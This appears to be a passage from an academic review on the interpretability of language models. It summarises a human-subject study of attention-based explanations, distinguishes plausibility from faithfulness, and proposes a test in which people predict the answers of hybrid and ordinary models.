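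The search also found no study that had people use a hybrid and an ordinary model and compared how well they understood each. Bhan (2023) tested explanations on people in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, but only for an ordinary transformer that classifies texts. Bhan scored each word by the attention it received from the part of the model that makes the classification, then measured how quickly and accurately people responded to these explanations and those of other methods. Bhan concludes that attention contains useful information for explaining a classifier. But the experiment tests whether explanations agree with human reasoning, so it measures how plausible they are, not how faithful they are to the model.

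To compare hybrids with ordinary models, researchers could show people a sentence with either the hybrid's parse or the ordinary model's attention, and ask them to predict the model's answer. The test would need to include many sentences that the models get wrong, because people could do well on the others just by knowing English.
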